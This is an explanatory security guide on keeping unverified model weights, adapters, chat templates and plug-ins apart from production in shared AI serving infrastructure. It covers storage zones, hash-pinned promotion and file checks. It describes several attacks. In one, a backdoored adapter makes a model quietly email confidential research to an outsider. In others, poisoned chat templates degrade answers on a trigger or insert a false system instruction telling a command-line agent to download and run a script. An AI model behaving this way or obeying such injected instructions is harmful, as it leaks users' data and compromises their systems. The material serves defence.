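# Containing unverified model weights, adapters and plug-ins in shared AI infrastructure

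## Model weights, adapters and plug-ins, and the systems they share

Organisations that use AI models seldom build every part themselves. They download weights, the learned numbers that determine what a model does, from public sites where anyone can publish. They add adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change how a larger base model behaves. They also add plug-ins, which are third-party code or instructions that let a model use a tool such as a search engine or a mailbox, and which vendors also sell as skills or tool servers. A component is anything that comes into an AI service from outside in this way, including the configuration files and scripts that come with the weights. It is unverified until it has passed the organisation's stated checks on file safety, origin and behaviour.

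The processors that run large models are expensive, so organisations tend to put many models and users on the same machines. A tenant is a team or customer that shares this infrastructure with others who should not see its data. Sharing easily turns into co-mingling, where checked and unchecked components are close enough to affect each other. A single bad file can then reach tenants who did not request it.

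A hypothetical firm serves 30 internal teams from one base model on a machine with eight graphics processors. The contracts team has found a third-party adapter whose publisher promises better reading of supply contracts. It asks the platform team to add the adapter to the shared model, along with a plug-in that searches the firm's documents. Nobody at the firm knows either publisher, and the other 29 teams have not heard about the request. The consequences of agreeing depend on where those files will go and what they will interact with on the way.

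### From the public hub to the first answer

Suppose the firm's base model is gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The path starts at Hugging Face, the largest public hub for model files, which hosted about 2.1 million models in January 2026 according to Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*. A "model" on the hub is really a folder of files. The folder for OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* had these main parts in October 2025:

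| File | What it does | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hold the learned numbers | About 65 GB in 15 files |
| Configuration | Names the architecture and its settings | 2 kB |
| Tokenizer | Splits text into the numbered pieces that the model reads | 28 MB |
| Chat template | Arranges a conversation into the form that the model expects | 17 kB |
| Loading code | Supplies Python code for architectures that standard software lacks | None in this folder |

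Nearly all of a model download's size is plain numbers, but the small files matter too. OpenAI edited the chat template after the first upload and left the weights alone, so two downloads under the same name could contain different templates. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the template, which is easy to mistake for formatting, is a program that the serving software runs at every request before the model processes the user's text.

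An adapter download can include the same extra files. 1stub's *mlops-basic*, a small adapter repository on the hub, contains its own tokenizer and chat template as well as a 76 MB adapter file. The contracts team thinks of its request as one adapter and one plug-in, but the platform team may have to review five or six files.

Files from the hub should go to a registry, which catalogues and stores the model files or software images that servers run. Some firms instead let servers pull files from the hub at startup. According to Red Hat's *LoRA backdoor threat* (2026), a guide to securing LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the common kind of adapter, any change to the public copy then goes live without the firm deploying anything. A registry prevents this but creates a different risk, because every server reads the same copy. The Coalition for Secure AI (2025), in *Establish Risks and Controls for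 the AI Supply Chain*, gives the example of an insider who exploits loose storage permissions to alter weights, compromising many downstream applications without anyone noticing.

Each server then keeps its own copy on disk. Hugging Face built its cache as a central one for all the libraries that depend on the hub, as Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system* explains, and several serving programs read the same folder. The layout in Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache* has two features that matter for separation:

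- The cache stores each file once, under its hash, a short value that software computes from a file and that changes if the file changes. Two revisions of a model that have a file in common both point to the single stored copy. The documented lookup goes from revision to file and has no step that recomputes the hash, so a file that someone alters in place keeps its old name. Siddiq and colleagues list tampered cache entries as a threat even when the public original is clean.
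- A branch name such as "main" is a small text file that points to one revision, and a new download by branch name moves the pointer. A server with instructions to load "main" may therefore load something different next month, depending on what another program on the machine has fetched since.

The serving engine is the software that loads a model onto processors and answers requests. The firm uses vLLM, an open-source engine, and vLLM's *Integration with Hugging Face* describes the loading sequence. The engine first reads the configuration file to determine the model type. If vLLM or Hugging Face's library supports that type, the engine uses code already on the server. If neither does, the configuration can point to Python code in the model's folder, which the engine imports only if the operator has turned on an option named trust_remote_code. The engine then loads the tokenizer and the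 weights. By default, it looks for weights in safetensors, a format that holds numbers and no code, and falls back to an older PyTorch format if it finds none. The safety of loading therefore depends on which files the publisher provides, unless the operator fixes the format.

An adapter can be added to a model that is already running. In Dynamo, NVIDIA's serving framework, running workers can load adapters from disk, cloud storage or the public hub, and they use one set of base weights for all of them (NVIDIA, *LoRA Adapters*). vLLM can also load adapters while running, but the feature is off by default, and its *Security* page tells operators to restrict it to trusted administrators.

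The path ends at the eight processors, whose memory holds the base weights, the adapters teams have added, and the working data of requests in progress. When a question arrives, the engine applies the template and the tokenizer, the processors compute the result, and the tokenizer turns it back into text. By default, vLLM lets requests that begin with the same text reuse stored work, even if different tenants sent them. So by the time the contracts team gets its first answer, the new adapter shares a disk, a running program and processor memory with the work of 29 other teams.

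The plug-in is separate from the weights and adapters and may well be able to reach more systems. It runs with whatever credentials it was given, which in the firm's case let it read internal documents. vLLM does not connect to any tool servers until an operator configures them. However, its demonstration tool for running Python code uses a container without network isolation by default, so code in that container may be able to reach internal services.

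### Three ways a component does harm

Some components contain code that runs when they are loaded. This may be loading code stored openly in the model's folder. Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories (1.74%). If the user allows it, that code runs with the same privileges as any other local Python program. Code may also be hidden inside the weights file, since some older formats can carry it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites about 100 harmful model files that the security firm JFrog reported on Hugging Face, one of which gave an outsider a command line on the victim's machine as soon as it loaded. Loading without visible harm is weak evidence that a component is safe, because hidden code may act later, when the model answers requests. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model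 Execution* (2026) includes this case in its threat model.

Plug-ins belong here too, since many of them are code. The same threat analysis cites a study of 98,380 public skills that confirmed 157 malicious ones, about one in 630. That is probably a minimum, because the study closely tested only the skills that an initial screening had flagged. The appropriate check in all these cases is to inspect files before anything opens them and to review any code they contain as the firm would review other software.

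A file that holds only data can also do damage if the software that reads it has a bug. Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machines, had such a bug in versions before 0.17.1. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7482* notice, a malformed model file could make Ollama read past the memory it had set aside and disclose API keys, system prompts and users' conversations. The *CVE-2026-7482* (2026) entry in OSV, a public vulnerability database, rates the flaw 8.8, or high. A scanner that looks for hidden programs would find none in such a file. It is more useful to check which version of the software the firm runs, whether it has the latest patches, and how much the process could leak if it failed anyway.

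Loaders with a reputation for safety can still be exploited. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, examined Keras and Skops, two tools whose makers present them as secure ways to load complete models, and found six previously unknown flaws that let a model file run code. They conclude that no file format can guarantee safe loading. The flaws in this area seem to be of familiar kinds. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) covers 295 security advisories for packages related to language models and finds no weakness peculiar to them; the most common weakness is code injection, with 24 occurrences. A firm with a working patch process can probably extend it to its serving engine, provided the engine is in its inventory.

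Weights can also make a model behave badly even when the files are clean and the software works as intended. Red Hat attached a 35 MB adapter, a file containing only numbers, to a clean model with 500 million parameters and gave the model an email tool. The modified model handled two ordinary requests correctly. On two requests that contained confidential drug research, it sent the data to an outside address and gave the user a normal-looking reply. The base model did nothing wrong on any of the four requests.

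This demonstration is small. It used four prompts, a tiny model and a stand-in for the mail system, and it comes from a company that sells the remedies. Still, it shows that inspecting the file would not have helped. Someone has to run the model and watch it, and even then a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, may not activate during the test. The demonstration does not show how often this happens outside laboratories. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes harmful hub files, but they are ordinary malware, and the paper does not document a learned backdoor among them.

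Chat templates fit none of these descriptions well. Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models, changing only the template and not the weights. When the input contained the trigger, average factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15%. They measured no loss on other inputs. The altered template is a program, but it only adds text to what the model reads, and the hub's automated scans passed it. Tokenizers raise a similar difficulty. According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), a changed tokenizer can alter how the model splits up dangerous text. The simplest check for both may be to compare them with the original developer's copies.

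The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) sorts 22 supply-chain threats into four groups, and its group for files and formats includes both code execution and hidden triggers. That is reasonable for a catalogue of threats, but someone choosing checks needs to separate the two, because a check that works on one is useless on the other. A file scanner will pass Red Hat's adapter. A behaviour test has to load the file, and by then any hostile code in it has already run. Patching the engine stops neither threat. File checks should therefore come before behaviour tests, and the tests should run on a machine that the firm can lose without serious harm.

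### Four questions inside the word "verified"

When colleagues call a model "verified", one may have compared a hash, another may recognise the publisher's name, and a third may have run a few prompts. Verification involves four separate questions, and a firm should record the answer to each separately.

| Question | How a firm can answer it | What a "yes" leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Are the files unchanged? | Compare their hashes with a recorded copy | Whether the recorded copy was any good |
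| Who made them? | Check a signature, cryptographic proof that the holder of a key vouched for exact files | Whether the maker was careful or honest |
| Are they safe to load? | Scan the files, restrict the formats, patch the engine | What the weights have learned |
| How does the model behave? | Test it in isolation | Triggers that no test happened to include |

Red Hat's adapter could pass the first three checks because its hash would match its own record, its maker could sign it, and the file contains only numbers. The reverse also happens, since a model that behaves perfectly in tests can arrive in a file that attacks the server.

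A model file's origin can be hard to establish because its publisher is often not the model's developer. Fogel and colleagues describe how developers typically release full-size weights, and volunteers then produce the compressed versions that users run, in GGUF, a format that packs weights, tokenizer and template into one file. A well-known model name on such a file identifies the original developer, but the firm learns little from it about who repackaged the model. The firm also cannot rely entirely on the hub. Hugging Face suffered an intrusion in July 2026, although its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models.

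Hugging Face's "Safe" label deserves the same caution. Hugging Face applies it to files when its scanners find no issue, and every file in OpenAI's listing has it. The label covers only whether a file is safe to load, and the scanners can miss problems. The poisoned templates of Fogel and colleagues passed the same scans.

The platform team cannot yet answer any of the four questions about the adapter or the plug-in that the contracts team requested. The adapter's web page gives a publisher's name and a download count. Whether the plug-in is harmful also depends partly on the documents that the firm lets it read. Both therefore enter the firm as unverified, and the firm must first decide where to keep the files while somebody finds out more.

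## Separating storage into zones

Reviewers need a place to examine the adapter and the plug-in where no production server can load them. Security teams can create one by dividing storage into zones. A zone is a set of storage, machines and credentials reserved for components of one trust level. A component moves to a more trusted zone only through promotion, a recorded step that a named person approves. The firm in the example could use three zones: intake, where downloads arrive; evaluation, where testers run them; and production, which supplies components to the model that all 30 teams use.

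### Who may do what in each zone

| | Intake | Evaluation | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Downloads that nobody has examined | Components that passed the file checks | Components that a named person approved |
| Who may write | The download job | The first copy job | The second copy job |
| Who may read | File scanners, the first copy job | Test machines, the second copy job | Serving engines |
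| Credentials on its machines | A read-only token for the public hub | Read access to this store | Read access to this store, plus what the live service needs |
| Network access | Outward to a short list of download sites | Its own store and a folder for test results | Internal systems, with no route to the public hub |

Platform engineers can read files in all three zones but cannot write to any of them.

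The intake zone has internet access but never runs what it downloads. A team that wants a model submits an address and an exact revision, and the download job fetches the files. Nobody uploads files from a laptop, so the firm always knows where a file came from.

Machines in the evaluation zone run unverified components, so they should hold nothing worth stealing and have no way to send data out. The University of Oxford's *Use Open-Source AI models safely*, a checklist for people who work with university data, recommends running first tests in an isolated sandbox with no access to production systems, credentials or sensitive data. The contracts team would therefore test its adapter on invented contracts.

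Production servers have no route to the public hub. If an engineer configures the engine with a model's public name, the load fails, and the engineer has to ask for the model to be promoted to the production zone. This restriction will sometimes annoy people, but without it they could bypass the other two zones.

Write access needs the tightest control, because someone who can write to a store can often run code on the machines that read from it. Orca Security, a cloud security firm, demonstrated this in 2025 on Azure Machine Learning, Microsoft's service for building and running models. Its test account could only read and write one storage area, but it could change scripts there that the service later ran. In one common setup, the account became owner of the customer's whole subscription. Microsoft replied that this was by design, because it treats access to the storage as equivalent to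 access to the machine. It did change the service to run jobs from a snapshot of the code, so later edits in storage do not affect jobs already scheduled. NetSPI's *Hijacking Azure Machine Learning Notebooks (via Storage Accounts)* describes a related flaw, since fixed, that could let even someone with a read-only role run code.

Microsoft's equivalence is a good rule for setting up zones. Before giving anyone write access to the production store, the firm should ask whether it would let that person log in to the production servers.

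Plug-ins that arrive as files or software images (programs packaged with everything they need to run) go through the same zones. Some plug-ins instead run on the publisher's servers, so the firm has no file to store. The publisher can change these plug-ins at any time, and storage zones do not protect against such changes.

### Promotion by exact hash

Kubernetes, an open-source system that many firms use to run software across machines, has promoted its own software images in this way for years. The original proposal, *KEP-1734* (2018), described a staging registry for tests and scans and a production registry for approved images. A maintainer puts an image in staging and proposes a change to a public list. Once the production registry's owners approve the change, a tool copies the image into production. The tool's documentation on pkg.go.dev shows a list that identifies each image by its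 SHA-256 hash, and the tool only reads from the staging registry.

According to *The Invisible Rewrite* (2026), Kubernetes' image promotion tool now checks each image's origin record and signature, copies the image with its hash unchanged, signs the copy and writes a record of the promotion. Software images are usually much smaller than model weights, but the same steps work for any file that has a hash.

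The approval should identify files by hash because a name can point to different files over time. The approval has to cover every file in the folder. If the approver of the contracts adapter signs off on the weights alone, the publisher's next chat template can come in under the same approval.

A file can also change between the check and the load. *Pickle in the Middle*, a 2026 report from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a flaw in the programming library that customers use to upload models to Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for building and running models. Two versions of the library picked a predictable default name for the bucket, a named container for files in cloud storage, and did not check who owned it, so they could send a customer's model to a stranger's bucket. The stranger then had about 2.5 seconds to replace the model before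 Google's service read it. If the serving side had compared the file with a hash that the customer recorded before the upload, it should have rejected the replacement.

Google made the default bucket name unpredictable and then, on April 15, 2026, added an ownership check. The Hacker News (2026) reported in June that the flaw had no CVE number, the public identifier that many vulnerability scanners depend on. A firm that uses the library may therefore have to check for itself which version it runs, including in notebooks and automated build jobs, and it should name its own bucket explicitly. Google had already patched a similar flaw in another part of Vertex AI in February. OSV's *CVE-2026-2473* (2026) lists model theft, model poisoning and code execution across tenants among the possible results of that earlier flaw.

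Copying in one direction protects the production credentials. Each copy job runs on its own machine, on the receiving side, and has read-only access to the store it copies from. Hostile code that takes over a test machine therefore finds no credential that can write to production. The job leaves the original files in place, so anyone with doubts can later compare the copy with the version that testers examined.

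Someone other than the requester should approve each component. The approval record should give the source address and revision, the hash of each file, the checks and their results, the approver, the date, and the teams that may use the component. People with write access to production should not be able to edit this record. Storing a model internally does not make it safe, as the Coalition for Secure AI's insider example illustrates. A store that refuses to overwrite existing files makes tampering harder, because a changed model has to appear as a new file that nobody has approved.

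Platform teams often compress a model or convert it to another format after testing, which changes its hash. The Coalition for Secure AI lists conversion as a separate point of attack, so the converted file should go back to evaluation as a new component. Teams also need a way to handle urgent changes. The Kubernetes proposal lets a small group bypass the process and write directly to production, and most firms will probably want the same for an emergency fix at night. If the serving engine loads only files whose hashes are in the promotion record, even people with emergency access have to add an entry to that record.

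A slow process is also a risk, because people find ways around it. Before the 2026 rewrite of the promotion tool, promotion jobs for core Kubernetes images regularly took more than 30 minutes and often failed. The rewrite introduced two bugs. Both blocked promotion for a few hours, but neither let an unapproved image through, which is how such a tool should fail.

### What the cyber agencies recommend

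Government guidance supports part of this design. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published advice on AI supply chains jointly with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, and updated it in March 2026. The agencies advise organisations to keep external data on dedicated isolated systems, test it automatically for malicious content and poisoning, and move it to internal systems only after verifying "a base level of security".

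For models, they recommend keeping a registry of specific versions that the organisation has verified, tested and approved, and verifying and testing each new version before anyone uses it. They also advise checking models on retrieval and treating everything from the web as untrusted.

The agencies do not describe zones, permissions or promotion steps for models. A firm could follow their advice fully and still keep a model under test in the same bucket as its approved models, where the same servers can read both. The agencies also leave firms to decide who approves a model and how much testing is enough, and tell them to choose among the measures based on their own risk assessment.

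It seems reasonable to extend the quarantine rule to models. The agencies want external data isolated because it may contain malicious content, and the same document explains how model files can hide malware. A firm that needs requirements an auditor can test could look at the *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards. Version 1.0 has 191 requirements at three levels of strictness, with chapters on model lifecycle, access control and the model supply chain. OWASP suggests at least the middle level for most production systems.

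### How separate stores become mixed again

A firm can draw three zones correctly and still lose the separation through some convenience that nobody thought of as part of the design.

The most common case is a disk cache that several users share. If a data scientist's notebook and the production engine run on the same machine and use the same download folder, a notebook that can write to the folder can change what the engine loads next. Siddiq and colleagues point out that the altered copy is already local, so later loads can run it without any network traffic. Network monitoring would not detect those loads. The production engine should therefore have its own folder, which only the copy job can write to, and should check the files' hashes when it starts.

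Deduplicated stores, including Hugging Face's cache, need similar care. Keeping a single copy of identical files saves space and is harmless inside one zone. But if names in intake and production point to the same physical file, as with hard links, a change made through one name also changes the other. Storage systems that remove duplicates at a lower level generally avoid this by writing changed data to a new place.

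A 2024 case at the business software company SAP involved both shared network drives and writable image registries. *SAPwned*, by the security company Wiz, reports what the company's researchers found when they signed up as ordinary customers of SAP AI Core, SAP's cloud service for training and running models. The service had to let customers run their own code, and it relied on a network restriction to keep that code away from everything else.

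After getting past the restriction, the researchers found several internal services that required no password. Six shared drives held customers' code and training data in folders sorted by customer ID. Another service exposed keys that allowed changes to the contents of SAP's image registry and software package server, so an attacker could have altered the software that other customers ran. The researchers also gained control of the whole cluster and could read customers' passwords for outside cloud accounts.

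SAP fixed the first flaw and replaced the exposed keys in February 2024, about three weeks after the report. Wiz got around that fix 12 days later using two new flaws. SAP had fixed everything by May 15, and Wiz published its findings in July, saying that no customer data had been compromised. The customer folders were separate in name only, since anyone who could reach the drive could open all of them. Wiz argues that passwords on the internal services could have reduced a complete takeover to a minor incident. Wiz sells cloud security, but its argument does not depend on buying anything.

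Image registries should have the same three zones as model storage. A serving engine is a software image, so anyone who can replace that image can control how every model loads without changing the weights.

The last route is a service account (an identity for software rather than a person) with access to every zone. Unit 42's *Double Agents* describes one that Google supplied by default. An AI agent deployed on Vertex AI ran under this account, which could read every storage bucket in the customer's project (Google's unit for grouping a customer's resources). Code inside the agent could obtain the account's credentials. In 2024, Unit 42 had similarly been able to list and read all of a project's storage from a model-tuning job.

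After the later finding, which The Hacker News reported in March 2026, Google rewrote its documentation and advised customers to use their own account with narrow permissions. Google also told Unit 42 that fixed controls stopped the default identity from altering Google's own production images. The customer's files could be stolen, which is serious for a firm whose adapters contain traces of private contracts.

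### Separate accounts or one labelled store

The firm could build its zones in one of two ways. The cheaper way is to keep all files in one store, give each a label such as "unverified" or "approved", and base access rules on the labels. The firm then keeps one copy of each file, can promote a file in about a second, and can search everything at once. A small platform team could run this without much trouble.

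The drawback is that anyone who can edit a label can promote a component, and one mistaken rule applies to all three zones. Separate buckets inside one cloud project are better, but they would not have helped in the case Unit 42 found, where Google's default identity could read every bucket in the project. Separate projects or accounts probably would have helped, because the customer-side access in that case did not extend beyond the project.

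The extra storage for separate accounts costs little, although people tend to object to them because model files are large. One package of Meta's Llama 3.1 in NVIDIA's catalogue takes up 131 GB, so keeping it in three zones adds about 263 GB. At an illustrative price of two US cents per gigabyte per month, the extra copies cost about $5 a month, or about $530 a month for a hundred such models. The firm can reduce this by deleting the intake copy once it has promoted or rejected the model. Staff time is likely to cost more, since somebody has to maintain three accounts and the access between them.

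Separate accounts can still fail. The Vertex AI upload flaw sent models out of the customer's project, and no boundary inside the firm would have prevented that. More accounts also mean more settings to get wrong. On balance, production should have its own account even in a small firm. Intake and evaluation could share one, with a separate bucket for each, because both hold files that the firm does not yet trust. Labels are still useful inside a zone, for example to record which team may use a component.

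### Finding the entry that breaks the separation

Suppose the platform team has set up three accounts and written down its permissions. A dash means no access.

| Identity | Intake | Evaluation | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download job | Write | – | – |
| File scanner | Read | – | – |
| First copy job | Read | Write | – |
| Test machines | – | Read | – |
| Second copy job | – | Read | Write |
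| Shared serving engine | – | Read | Read |
| Platform engineers | Read | Read | Read |

The second copy job can write to production, but it only copies files with approved hashes and never loads them. The platform engineers can read everything, which is a reason to choose them carefully, but their accounts do not load models either.

The faulty entry is the shared serving engine's read access to evaluation. Somebody probably added it so that the contracts team could try its adapter without waiting. A serving engine reads a component in order to load it, so this access lets the adapter skip promotion without anyone writing to the production store. If the adapter's files exploit a bug in the engine, the exploit runs inside the process that is answering questions for the other 29 teams.

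The team should remove that entry and give the contracts team its own small engine in the evaluation zone. That requires another copy of the base model and a graphics processor with enough memory for the model's 65 GB of weights. The processor will cost far more than storing the duplicate files, and if the firm goes back to sharing, it will most likely be to avoid that expense.

The table lists only the permissions that the team granted on purpose, so a default identity like Google's would not appear in it. The team can check for unintended access by logging in as each identity and trying what the table forbids. After the correction, ten cells have a dash, and a read and a write should both fail in each of them. A write should also fail in the eight read-only cells. A script can repeat these 28 attempts every night, and the team should investigate any that succeed.

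## Checking files before any system loads them

The contracts team's adapter and plug-in are now in the intake zone, where scanners can read them but no machine will run them. The firm can do most of the useful checks there, because they need only names, hashes and file contents. The procedure below starts with the checks that take the least effort. Steps 1 to 5 take place in intake. Steps 6 and 7 have to load the weights, so they belong on a disposable machine in the evaluation zone.

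| Step | What the firm does | What stops the request |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm the publisher | Follows the link from the developer's own website | The link leads to a different account |
| 2. Pin an exact revision | Records the full commit identifier | The request gives only a model name or a branch |
| 3. Fetch once | Downloads only the files the engine needs and records their hashes | A later step needs something else from the public hub |
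| 4. Refuse bundled code | Holds back every script and Python file | The model cannot load without them |
| 5. Scan | Runs scanners over every remaining file | An alarm, or a file that the scanner cannot open |
| 6. Convert | Rewrites the weights in a format that holds only numbers | The loader that does the conversion refuses the file |
| 7. Load once under observation | Records the files, programs and network addresses that the load touches | Anything outside the expected list |

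A stopped request goes to a person, who can reject the component or approve an exception and write down why.

### Names that lead to the wrong model

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and masks personal details in text. Its genuine repository is openai/privacy-filter (The Hacker News, 2026). In early May a different repository, Open-OSS/privacy-filter, reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list. According to *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), by the AI security company HiddenLayer, the second repository's owner had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and added an instruction to run a script from the repository. On Windows, that script fetched a program that stole saved passwords, session cookies and cryptocurrency wallets.

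Before Hugging Face removed the repository, its page showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes after less than 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated, since 657 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names matching one of two machine-generated patterns. The download count on the contracts adapter's page is therefore very weak evidence that the adapter is safe.

The script downloaded the harmful command from a public text-sharing site, so the attacker could change the command at any time without editing the repository. A reviewer who read every file at an exact revision would have found only a script that downloads something and runs it, which is reason enough to reject the folder.

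Requesters should start from the developer's own website and follow its link to the hub, because a search on the hub can list the copy first. Hugging Face gives some organisations a verified badge, but Siddiq and colleagues point out that the badge confirms identity and involves no security audit. Neither method helps much with the contracts adapter, since nobody at the firm knows who published it. The firm should record its origin as unknown and rely more on the remaining steps.

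Downloading a model by its correct name can still fetch the wrong model. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), from Unit 42, examines what happens to names on Hugging Face when their owners leave. A model's full name consists of the account name and the model name. When an organisation deletes its account, anyone can register the account name and upload a model under the old full name.

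If the old owner deleted the account without moving the model, downloads fail until somebody claims the name. If the owner moved the model to another account first, Hugging Face redirects requests to the new location and downloads still seem to work. The redirect ends when a stranger registers the old name, and from then on the same request fetches the stranger's model.

Saraf and Balassiano found models that Google's Vertex AI still listed as verified although the original accounts no longer existed. They registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model that would give them remote access. When they deployed it through Vertex AI, they gained control of the container that served it. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Google now scans daily for models without an owner and blocks their deployment, but the researchers also found thousands of open-source projects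 that refer to names anyone could claim.

Pinning a revision deals with this well. Git, the version-control system the hub uses, derives a commit identifier from the repository's contents, so a new owner cannot put different files behind the old identifier, and the download fails instead. Saraf and Balassiano also advise searching the firm's code for model names, including in default settings, comments and documentation, where people tend to forget them.

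### Code that arrives with the model

Most models need no code of their own, so intake can hold back every Python file and script without much loss. This is safer than leaving the files in place and relying on the setting that blocks them from running. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* describes research by the security firm Zafran, which found several ways a model's own code could run in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generation models, without the user's permission.

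The library checked for custom code at one point and loaded the code at another. Anything that made the two steps see different files defeated the check. There were three kinds of mismatch:

- The check overlooked a file with a particular name, which the loader would still run.
- The library made two requests to the hub, about 0.3 seconds apart, and checked only the result of the first. An attacker who changed the configuration between them could add code.
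- One way of loading a model from a local copy skipped the check entirely.

Hugging Face fixed these flaws in version 0.38.0, released on May 1, 2026, by moving the check to the step that loads the code. Zafran also reported a similar flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's main library for language models, and says Hugging Face has acknowledged it.

Fetching the files once removes the gap between the two requests, because every later step reads the same copy from the firm's own storage. It does not fix the local-copy flaw, which affects firms that keep their own copies. However, if the folder contains no code and the server cannot reach the hub, a faulty check has no code to let through.

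Some models need custom code, and a few sources offer little else. Siddiq and colleagues found it in all 26 repositories of PyTorch Hub and all 16 of OpenMMLab, a collection of computer-vision models. Automated tools give a reviewer limited help with this code. In their tests, the model-file scanners PickleScan and ModelScan reported nothing in the code that runs at loading, because both mainly examine saved weights. General code checkers raised too many alerts. On Hugging Face repositories, over 98% of the alerts from one of them, CodeQL, came from a single rule about timing.

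Somebody therefore has to read the code, but probably not all of it. Siddiq and colleagues traced which files loading a model could reach, which narrowed 128,487 Python files to 67,009. Their method can miss code that Python selects only while running, so it is best used to decide what to read first. Once a reviewer approves the code, the firm can install it on its servers as ordinary software with a version number and leave trust_remote_code off. Users then don't have to decide whether to turn on a setting they often misunderstand. In the discussions that Siddiq and colleagues analysed, many developers thought it only allowed the library to read a model's description.

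### How a pickle file runs code

Older weights formats are dangerous because they use pickle, Python's built-in way of saving objects. Pickle can save almost anything a Python program holds in memory, which made it convenient for researchers and a natural choice for PyTorch, the most widely used library for building models.

A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object. Python works through them using a stack, a pile of values where each instruction adds something to the top or takes something off. To rebuild one block of weights, the instructions do roughly this:

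1. Import, by name, the function that builds a block of weights.
2. Put the block's shape and the location of its numbers on the stack.
3. Call the function with those values and leave the finished block on the stack.

The format lets the first instruction name any function. A hostile file can name one that runs operating-system commands, put a command on the stack, and use the third instruction to call the function with that command. This works even if the loading software has no bugs, because loading a file means following its instructions. The command runs during loading, so inspecting the result afterwards is too late to stop it.

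Unlike pickle files, Safetensors and GGUF files cannot name a function for the software reading them to call. Safetensors, which Hugging Face released in 2022, starts with a header that lists the name, number type, shape and position of each block of numbers. The rest of the file is the numbers, which the software copies into memory. A GGUF file contains a header, a table of settings, a list of blocks and then the numbers. Both formats store less than pickle, which can hold a complete custom object. Software that reads Safetensors must already know how to build the model that the numbers belong to.

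### What numbers-only formats leave exposed

A model file that contains no instructions can still do harm through the material that accompanies its weights. For *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on November 26, 2026, and found five malicious GGUF repositories from two actors. By the next day, the five had 2,428 downloads and were still online. That figure counts downloads, so fewer people may have been affected than the title suggests.

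An actor called Mir2k published two models with a Windows remote-control program hidden at the end of each file. GGUF software reads only the parts of a file that the header points to, so the models worked normally and the program did nothing. On November 26, Mir2k changed the chat templates. The new templates contained an instruction to begin every answer with a command that would extract and start the hidden program if the user ran it. A firm that had pinned an earlier revision would have had the hidden program but not the template with that instruction.

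When a trigger phrase appeared, the other actor's templates inserted a false system instruction directing an AI agent with command-line access to download and run a script. Fogel and colleagues had demonstrated similar templates in the laboratory, and this is evidence that real attackers have used them. Five repositories in 3.27 million is a very small share, but a scan of this kind finds only the tricks it is designed to detect.

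At intake, a scanner can detect bytes hidden at the end of a file by using the position and size of each block, given in the header, to calculate where the last block ends. It can then reject any file that continues past that point. The Safetensors loader already rejects files that their blocks do not fill exactly. An antivirus program is a poor substitute for this check. Mir2k's first file had half a megabyte of filler after the program to mislead scanners that read only the end, and its second held the program in compressed form, without any recognisable signature.

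Templates need a separate check because models in Safetensors format have them too, and converting the weights does not change the template. The firm can replace a model's template with the original developer's version from a pinned revision.

Configuration files can also cause code to run. In Keras, a library for building neural networks, a model's configuration describes its layers as text, and the loader creates them by name. In early 2025, researchers disclosed a flaw that let such a file run code even with Keras's "safe mode" on. Hugging Face added a scanner rule for the flaw, but other scanners on its hub still missed it weeks later, according to *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*.

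Digregorio and colleagues distinguish files that describe a complete model from files that hold only its weights. A complete description gives its author some control over which parts of the library run. A weights-only file gives its author much less control, but the code for the model's architecture must then come from another source that the firm has to trust. For common language models, the firm can use the patched library already on its servers.

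The software that reads model files can still have bugs, as Ollama's memory leak showed. An intake check that every size and position listed in the header fits inside the file would probably stop some malformed files, but patching that software matters more.

### Scanners, restricted loaders and observed loading

Three kinds of tool are meant to separate harmful files from harmless ones. Scanners read a file without loading it. Restricted loaders load the file but allow only certain functions. Observed loading runs the file normally in isolation and records what it does. Researchers have published a new tool of each kind since 2025, and each team tested its own tool.

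PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, checks the function names in a pickle file against lists of safe and dangerous functions. But a harmless model and an attack can use the same function. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that PickleScan wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models, about 25%. The sample leaned towards difficult cases, since Hugging Face had no scan result for 685 of the files and had labelled the other 21 "unsafe". Manual inspection found nothing malicious in those 21. Most were ordinary image-recognition models that used a general-purpose Python function to rebuild one of their parts.

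DITTO, the researchers' own scanner, examines how a file uses each function. It simulates the pickle instructions, recording imports and calls without executing them. It then removes the routine steps and passes the rest to a language model, which judges whether they look like normal rebuilding or an attack. On a benchmark of 959 harmless and 92 malicious models, DITTO caught every malicious one and wrongly flagged about seven harmless ones, or 0.7%. A scan took about four seconds, versus 0.2 seconds for PickleScan.

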